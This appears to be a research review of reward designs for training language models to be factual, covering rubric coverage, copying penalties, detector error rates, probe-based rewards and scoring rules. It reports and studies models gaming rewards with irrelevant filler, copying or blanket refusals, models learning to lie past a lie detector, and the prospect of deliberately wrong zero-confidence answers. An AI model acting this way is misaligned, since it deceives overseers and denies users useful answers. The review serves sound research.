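Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. The model had first learned to imitate its own most accurate answers. They used VeriScore to count claims and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model:

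| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

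When rewarded for precision and detail, the model had the highest precision in the table and many more supported claims, but the judge ranked its answers lowest. It had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law, each of which would raise both precision and detail.

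The relevance part raised the win rate to 54.4% with little loss of precision. That result comes from a run without the detail part, the version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose as their main model. Adding a small detail bonus increased the number of facts but slightly lowered the win rate, and a bonus ten times larger pushed the win rate below 50% again.

These results come entirely from automatic graders, and no human checked the claims. About 11 of the 23 points of precision gained over the starting model came from the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. Relevance also remains a weak point. In a rerun with a tenth of the training, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of biographies.

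### Specifying what an answer should cover

A general preference for relevance doesn't specify which information is missing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give each question a rubric, a list of required and optional points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list, and another model merged the two into one with at most 25 points.

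The coverage score C gives up to 0.8 for required points and, once an answer includes all of them, up to 0.2 for optional points. An answer with three of four required points scores 0.6, however many optional points it includes.

The grounding score G is 1 if every factual sentence has support, from the supplied document or, when there is none, from general knowledge. A single unsupported sentence makes it 0. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts with different combinations of these scores. Half of the prompts came with a document to answer from. One combination used grounding with the detail and relevance bonuses from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The table averages four benchmarks, two judges and, for the claims, all factual sentences:

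| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| G with detail and relevance bonuses | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1 for relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions required. Rewarding coverage alone increased coverage, but the model wrote more than twice as many claims, and the share of answers free of unsupported sentences fell to less than one in ten.

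The last combination with grounding, which Wang and colleagues prefer, improved both measures over the starting model. It doesn't push the model towards silence, because added content can outweigh the risk of an unsupported sentence. Extending an answer from one of four required points to all four raises C from 0.2 to 0.8, which adds 0.24 to the reward, while an unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5. The extension therefore raises the expected reward if it adds less than a 48% chance of such a sentence. Under the grounding-only reward, extra content never justifies any added risk. Coverage also lets the training algorithm distinguish between answers when all eight samples contain an unsupported sentence, since grounding alone gives them all 0.

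The drop in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 overstates the harm from the grounding reward. About 70% of the drop comes from one of the four benchmarks, biographies written without any source. On that benchmark, coverage fell from about 0.39 in the starting model to below 0.05 in every trained version. This includes the version rewarded only for coverage, so something other than the grounding reward must have caused the fall.

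The evidence is clearest on questions with a supplied document, where the grounding-only reward raised the share of fully grounded answers from 0.44 to 0.81 but cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and halved the number of claims. The preferred combination raised grounding to 0.58 and coverage to 0.75. On the other two benchmarks, the grounding-only reward slightly increased coverage.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding grounding alone raised the share of fully grounded answers from 0.206 to 0.512 but cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. This model's answers shrank so quickly early in training that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. Rewarding grounding and coverage equally raised both, to 0.499 for grounding and 0.457 for coverage.

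The grounding-only reward also damaged performance on unrelated tasks. One test, CL-bench, measures how well a model learns from material in its prompt, using checklists. The other is creative writing, where a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model:

| Reward | Qwen, CL-bench | Qwen, creative writing | Llama, CL-bench | Llama, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
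| G | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1 for relevance | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The creative-writing results are more surprising than the CL-bench results, because CL-bench suits a model trained on checklists. A penalty for unsupported facts made the models worse at writing fiction, even though fiction doesn't need factual support. The models may have learned to write less in general.

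Rubrics written by stronger models can require facts that the trained model never learned, which encourages it to guess. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead build a checklist from the model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers per question from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones. The reward combines coverage of this checklist, accuracy on its items, and a score from a small truthfulness model that judges every claim without searching.

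For Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, using the truthfulness score alone raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. Using only the two checklist scores left precision and recall nearly unchanged. Putting half of the weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each checklist score raised precision to 0.552 and recall to 0.681.

The conflict between accuracy and completeness also appears at 14 billion parameters, and a mixed reward eases it there too. But on another benchmark, LongFact, recall rose slightly even when the truthfulness score was the only reward.

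### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, got good results with a much simpler reward, which has no term for detail, relevance or coverage. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages, and the reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

This reward gives 1 to "I don't know" and to any claim that the pages neither support nor contradict, so it is more lenient than the reward for entirely correct answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues describe. In the biography of de Lesseps, changing 1871 to 1869 would raise the reward from 0 to 1, even if the story about riding were invented.

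On Qwen3-8B, this binary reward cut the hallucination rate in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and a continuous VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general skills. The score on AlpacaEval, where a judge rates answers to everyday instructions, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. The average over ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 before training to 62.2 with the binary reward.

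The model learned to write biographies with fewer claims, 13.6 instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong. In short question answering, it began to abstain, and did so on 55% of questions about little-known facts. When told to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

This is surprising because a single verdict on the whole answer should favour short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with 10 claims receives an average reward of 0.60, and one with 30 claims receives 0.21. Wang and colleagues' grounding score is also all-or-nothing, and it led to less detailed answers and weaker skills. Several plausible reasons could explain the different results, but neither team tested the other's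 reward.

The best-supported explanation is how strongly training penalized the model for drifting from its starting point. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different weights for this penalty. With a weight of 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, but with 0.003 its answers stayed informative. Wang and colleagues list no such penalty among their shared settings, and they used a learning rate three times as high.

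Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so their claim that skills survived partly reflects this rule. The model trained on VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval, which suggests the rule protected it less.

A second difference is how the rules treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Wang and colleagues told their judge to mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt backed it. Under that rule, one true but hard-to-confirm statement earns the whole answer no credit, so leaving it out is often the only safe choice. The contradiction rule doesn't penalize such statements. This difference can't be the full explanation, because Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction, and the model responded by adding true but less relevant statements. Converting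 a VeriScore reward to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 also lowered answer quality.

The two teams also measured different things. Counting correct claims in a biography doesn't show whether it includes the important ones, because a model could keep 8.6 correct claims and still drop a required point in favour of a trivial one. In addition, much of the coverage loss in Wang and colleagues' average comes from the puzzling results on biographies without a source. The disagreement is therefore probably smaller than the main figures suggest.

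For open questions with patchy evidence, the binary reward seems reasonable if developers tune the drift penalty and monitor answer length. When the model answers from a supplied document, an explicit coverage score is safer, because the all-or-nothing grounding reward removed more useful content in that setting than in any other.

### Copying from the source

A model that is given a document can also avoid the penalty by copying sentences from it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The basic reward was the share of sentences in an answer that those passages supported.

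A copied sentence almost always has support. If a model copies a share ρ of its sentences, and the support rates are s_c for copied sentences and s_a for its own, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the model's own sentences have support, copying half of the answer raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.875, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable. In a set of answers labelled by people, 12.2% of the models' own sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so the detector doesn't explain the whole gap.

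Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and then tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying. An "empty" sentence here is one that the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Answers matching the key |
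|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The plain reward became nearly perfect while the answers shrank to about one sentence, mostly copied. Each penalty blocked one way of raising the reward but left others available. The drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty's weight was set to the measured difference s_c − s_a, so that a copied sentence should earn no more than an original one. It stopped the copying, but the model then refused almost two thirds of the questions.

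Their solution gives credit for each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it and it is neither empty nor copied. It counts as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more. The training algorithm compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the group of sampled answers. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last, and adding or dropping one doesn't directly change the reward of its neighbours.

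Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage computed for the whole answer. Among the sentences it would have affected in samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 75.5% of the good ones, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters this way and tested each on five question sets. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by a median of 46%. In a human check of one model's answers, the share of sentences that lacked support fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

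Because the fix gives no reward for refusing, the trained models refused less often, even on questions that the passages couldn't answer. A close paraphrase also passes the copying test, although near-copies became rarer in most settings. In legal or medical work, where a reader may want the exact wording, copying isn't a fault and the plain reward may be preferable.

### Penalties on single reasoning steps

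Scoring whole answers causes a similar problem in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the final answer is right, training reinforces every step that led to it, including invented ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions about news articles. The articles supported 67% of the model's final answers, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences were harmless asides. When only the steps that mattered for the answer were counted, 39% of the reasoning texts had no unsupported steps.

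To test whether such errors matter, Nie and colleagues took correct answers with faulty reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the faulty steps. The small model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. This is an upper estimate, because each case had five candidate questions and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, the faulty steps often reflected a real misreading of the article.

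FaithRL gives each sentence of the reasoning a reward of +1 or −1. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, a small classifier compares each sentence with the source, and the sentence gets +1 if the source supports it and −1 if it doesn't.

A model could collect many +1 rewards by repeating safe statements. FaithRL therefore deducts 0.2 the first time a supported sentence closely restates an earlier one, 0.4 the second time, and so on until a restatement earns 0. A further penalty discourages repeated phrases.

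The method also uses resampling. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there. The two versions share the same opening, so any difference in their rewards comes from the part after the cut.

Nie and colleagues compared FaithRL with GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. Both columns average five question sets, and accuracy measures word overlap with the answer key:

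| Model and training | Answers supported by the source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled model, untrained | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| 1.5B distilled model, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| 1.5B distilled model, FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, final answer only | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7% |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the distilled model's answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less faithful. FaithRL made both more faithful. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in reasoning that led to a correct answer fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

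The penalties on single steps account for only part of the improvement. When Nie and colleagues removed the resampling and kept the penalties, the share of supported answers from the distilled model dropped to 67.2%, close to its starting level, although accuracy was still 54.3%. Telling the model that a step is wrong seems to help much less than also giving it a better continuation from the same point. The main experiments cover models below 2 billion parameters and questions with short answers, so whether the same penalties would improve the reasoning behind a long biography or report is unknown.

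## How far can a hallucination detector be trusted as a source of reward?

Fact-checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones, and as the penalty grows, the mistaken flags do more and more damage.

### How detector errors move the break-even probability

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any published study, shows the effect. Suppose a true claim earns v and any claim the detector flags costs λ. The detector flags a share s of false claims and a share f of true ones. A claim with probability p of being true then earns, on average,

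p(v − λf) − (1 − p)λs

This is positive only if

p > λs / (v + λ(s − f))

With a perfect detector, s is 1 and f is 0, and for v = 1 the threshold is the familiar λ/(1 + λ). The table compares that with a detector that flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones:

| Penalty λ | Threshold, perfect detector | Threshold, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
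| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | No claim is worth making |

At a penalty of 0.5, the detector's missed errors matter slightly more than its mistaken flags, so the model can make riskier claims without losing reward on average. At 1, the two kinds of error cancel out, and above 1, the mistaken flags matter more. At 9, even a claim that is certainly true loses 0.8 on average, because it earns 1 and has a 20% chance of incurring the penalty of 9.

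Once the penalty λ exceeds v/f, the model earns the most reward by saying nothing, whatever it knows. The largest usable penalty therefore depends on how rarely the detector flags true claims, and catching more false claims doesn't raise it.

Many rewards are even stricter because they give v only for claims the detector accepts. A true claim that the detector flags then gets no credit and also incurs the penalty. With the same detector and a penalty of 3, this raises the threshold from 0.86 to about 0.92.

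### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, to see whether the published gains would survive independent training and a shared test:

- FLAME ranks a model's own answers by factual precision and trains on pairs of better and worse ones.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers and abstentions, and adds a fact-checking score for the reasoning.
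- FactGRPO uses the reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- FAITH estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows an answer, writes the estimate into the prompt and bases part of the reward on it.

None of the five fully reproduced its published results in its original setup. FLAME made biographies more accurate, as claimed, but also made the model less helpful. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points on F1@100, while a retrained version lost 2.6 points. The retrained version used a different, smaller model and left out the general training data included in the original.

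For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), biographies and a set of everyday factual requests called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore checked the long answers against ten web search results per claim. The last column combines precision and recall after a language model has removed irrelevant claims:

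| Training | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
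| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO raised F1 by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18 points and FAITH lost 25.

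The rewards were poor measures of factuality. Amatya and colleagues used each method's reward to score every model's answers. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check.

KnowRL showed that training can easily collapse into refusals. The released code used a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Models trained at that higher rate, or without the initial imitation stage, ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. With the imitation stage and the paper's learning rate, the model refused only 0.2%. A formatting error had also cut the number of facts the checker could extract by more than half, but fixing it didn't prevent the collapse.

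The score for KnowRL's released model hid a similar problem. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The long answers had a different fault, "filler", meaning the supported but irrelevant claims already noted in FactGRPO's biographies. Filler appeared in 36% to 46% of the long answers from each method that wrote them. FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of such claims. One answer scored 0.93 for factuality although it described garden designers in general instead of the one in the question.

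That answer came from a run without the relevance bonus. A rerun with the bonus gave similar results because the bonus adds at most 0.1. But FactGRPO's share of biographies with filler was at the bottom of the range, so its reward may have failed to remove an existing tendency rather than created a new one.

These results don't show that the methods would fail with full training. Amatya and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small added weights, instead of the whole model. They ran each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with less training than in the original papers. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training steps and, in its original setup, about a tenth of its published gain in precision. The findings about the detectors are firmer because they don't depend on the training budget.

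### How often the verdicts are wrong

Two of the researchers independently judged whether the search results supported each of the same 300 claims, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, so even careful people often disagree about what counts as support. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

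Those figures give rough values for s and f. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography. If the audit's error rates apply there, it flagged about 97% of unsupported claims but also about 32% of supported ones. With v = 1, a penalty of 3 would require the model to be about 98% sure of a claim, rather than 75%. With any penalty above about 3.1, the model would score better by leaving out even a claim it was certain of. These are only estimates, because the audit sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and left out those on which the annotators disagreed.

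The share of true claims that VeriScore flags is probably even higher. The annotators saw only the retrieved pages, so they also marked true claims as unsupported when the search found no evidence for them.

Changing the evidence affected measured precision more than changing the training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that answered at length. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model to above it.

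Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model. Two runs of claim extraction on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Verifiers can disagree widely about the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit comments. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a language model acting as judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged only 8.7%. Penalising only the claims that both flag would penalise fewer supported claims by mistake, but it would also miss more unsupported ones.

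Better search would solve only part of the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors on claims for which the search collection contained complete evidence. In 56 of them, the judge had all of that evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. A common mistake was to answer "not enough information" when the evidence settled the matter. Most of these mistakes came from a set of real-world claims, where the right verdict often requires an inference.

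### Why true but obscure claims attract penalties

The calculation above assumed that every true claim is equally likely to be flagged by mistake, but the risk is probably higher for obscure claims.

Less is written about obscure subjects, so a true claim about one may have no page to support it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples of the claims. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. A rule that treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination would penalise about 32% of the claims checked, although Wikipedia contradicts fewer than one in 25 of those penalised. Some of the unsettled claims are surely invented, but the check can't show how many.

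*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search tools also find evidence less reliably when a subject is rare. Shared names make this worse. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* that search systems were twice as likely to fetch the wrong documents for the less popular of two people or things with the same name. A true statement about a little-known painter can then look unsupported, or even false, because the search returned pages about a famous footballer of the same name.

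None of these studies directly measured how the rate of mistaken flags changes with the obscurity of the subject, but the effect on the reward could be severe. Suppose the detector flags 5% of true claims about famous subjects and 40% of true claims about obscure ones, and catches 80% of false claims in both cases. With a penalty of 3, a claim about a famous subject is worth making if it is at least 74% likely to be true, while a claim about an obscure subject loses 0.2 on average even if it is certain to be true.

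Training on a reward from a search-based fact-checker teaches a model to favor claims that a search engine can confirm. The model would receive a higher reward for writing that a painter "studied in Paris" than for correctly naming her teacher, if the search could confirm only the first claim. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar effect in training on human preferences, where models can adopt a generic style that omits rare details and can refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects. Fact-checking penalties may well have the same effect, though the survey concerns a different kind of reward.

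A partial remedy is to penalize contradicted claims more than claims without evidence. Verifiers that label the two separately, such as Li and colleagues' verifier, make this possible. But even the "refuted" label needs checking. A person reviewed 99 of the verdicts in LLMpedia and marked only 24 claims as refuted, while the judge had marked 33, so at least nine of the judge's 33 were mistaken.

### Probes as a source of reward

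A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and needs no web search during scoring. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They can contain information about whether a claim is false even when the model can't reliably output that information.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their method works in four steps:

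1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the checkable claims from Gemma's answers and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
2. One probe learns to locate such claims in a text, and another learns to predict their labels.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the program asks Gemma in a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes estimate how likely the retraction or correction is to have resolved the problem. The program multiplies that estimate by ratings for clarity and relevance to get the reward.

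The method therefore rewards good repairs and doesn't directly penalise the original hallucination.

During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. If they read activations from the model being trained, training could raise the reward by changing those activations without making the text more accurate. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model being trained can change its score only by changing what it writes.

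The main result was a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it required extra processing while the model was answering. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 points came from the model writing more carefully after repairs were inserted into its answer as it wrote, and the remaining 13 came from the repairs themselves. The setup that reached 58% also generated 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to pick one. With the same detection probes and inserted repairs, the untrained model hallucinated about 31% less.

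Even so, the 10% reduction is encouraging, because the model's answers contained almost as many checkable claims after training (63.4 on average) as before (63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

In one test on the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims the detection probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. The reward probes were still much better than asking Gemma to grade its own repairs. When each method chose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

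Probes are a much cheaper source of reward than Gemini with web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they can reproduce its mistakes about obscure claims. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools, so the evaluation could contain the same mistakes. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

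### When a detector produces honesty or evasion

A model can still learn to evade a detector that reads a frozen copy, by writing text that the detector misjudges. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when this happens, using a probe that also reads the original model, not the one in training.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the deceptive reply denies a fault recorded in its log. They deliberately made undetected lies attractive by scoring them 2, compared with 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a detected lie. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless the detector alerts them.

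Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their replies when the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it caught, was below about 70%. When the rate was 95%, they lied in 8% of their replies.

The danger point would be much lower if every lie had the same chance s of being caught. A lie would then earn 2 − 3s on average, which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever s is above one third. But some lies are harder to catch than others, and training reinforces the ones the detector misses, so the detector's average performance before training overstates the protection it gives during training.

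The training algorithm also affected how often models lied. Cundy and Gleave trained some models with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies instead of generating new ones. With realistic detectors, these models lied in less than 25% of replies. DPO gives a model little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses, whereas GRPO generates many replies during training and reinforces those that earn high rewards.

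Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model also helped. Under GRPO, it brought deception close to zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies, but made much less difference when the detector caught about 90%. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, strongly penalising drift from an honest model, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has learned to evade the first.

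These thresholds may not carry over to other settings. The experiments used one dataset, simulated raters and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the detector was trained on the same kind of examples that it later judged. Larger models may be easier to probe, but they may also learn to exploit a detector's gaps faster. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weak drift penalties, which would remove one of the safeguards.

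### What happens when wrong answers slip through

Missed errors are less dangerous when they receive no more reward than correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with computer programs, using a set of tests as the detector. A "false positive" there is a wrong program that passes the tests, the equivalent of a hallucination that a fact-checker misses.

Zhang preregistered the analysis for the main comparison. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang trained two groups of models with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 additional tests per task. Each group had five training runs of 400 steps.

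The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm. When both groups were graded on new tasks with the additional tests, the models trained on the weaker tests scored 0.20 points lower. The statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

Some of the inflated reward did go to incorrect programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 training programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as time limits or defects in the additional tests. The stricter checker therefore caught more errors but also rejected some acceptable programs, and a stricter fact-checker involves the same trade-off.

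Training didn't seem to teach the models to exploit the weak tests. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow. Two other model families gave similar results, including in 800-step runs, although those runs had enough statistical power in only one family.

A theoretical result from Rad and colleagues, which Zhang cites, helps explain this. It predicts that training will suppress wrong answers as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (s > f in the notation above). The original tests met that condition on average, but there were large differences between tasks. On tasks where Zhang's check before training had found weak tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

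The difference in rewards probably explains much of the contrast with the lie-detector experiment. An undetected lie there earned twice as much as the truth, while a wrong program that passed earned the same as a correct one. A hallucination penalty could resemble either case. If the rest of the reward depends only on correctness, a missed hallucination earns no extra reward. If it comes from a judge who favors detailed and confident answers, an invented detail that the fact-checker misses may earn more than an honest omission.

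Zhang's results come from small models and fairly short training, and they don't rule out harm from other patterns of error. Random mistakes tend to average out, but a checker that accepts the same wrong answer every time keeps reinforcing that answer. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately adding such errors caused anything from a plateau to a complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors.

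Developers can look for such patterns before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. That failure rate closely predicted where training would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of these programs. Developers could test a fact-checker in a similar way by sampling the untrained model's answers and having people check both the accepted and the rejected claims. Obscure subjects need their own sample, because a penalty that works for well-documented claims could give the model less reward for stating true but obscure ones than for omitting them.

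## How can a reward penalise overconfidence without teaching the model to fail on purpose?

The model can state how likely each answer is to be correct, and the reward can penalise a mistake more when this stated confidence is higher. But a model can then escape the whole penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

### Scoring a stated probability

Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Two penalties are common:

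- The Brier penalty is (c − a)², the squared distance between the confidence and the outcome.
- The logarithmic penalty is −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. These are its average penalties for different stated confidences:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
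| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Both are lowest at 0.7, the true probability. A formula with this property for every probability is a proper scoring rule. For the Brier penalty the reason is easy to see, because the average works out as

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

where p is the chance of being right. The model controls only the second part through its stated confidence, and that part is zero when c = p.

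Squaring the distance between c and a matters. If the penalty were the distance itself, the average penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4c, so the model would do best by always claiming certainty.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence incurs a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 100%, the Brier penalty rises only to 1, while the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite.

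### Why a scoring rule alone rewards failure

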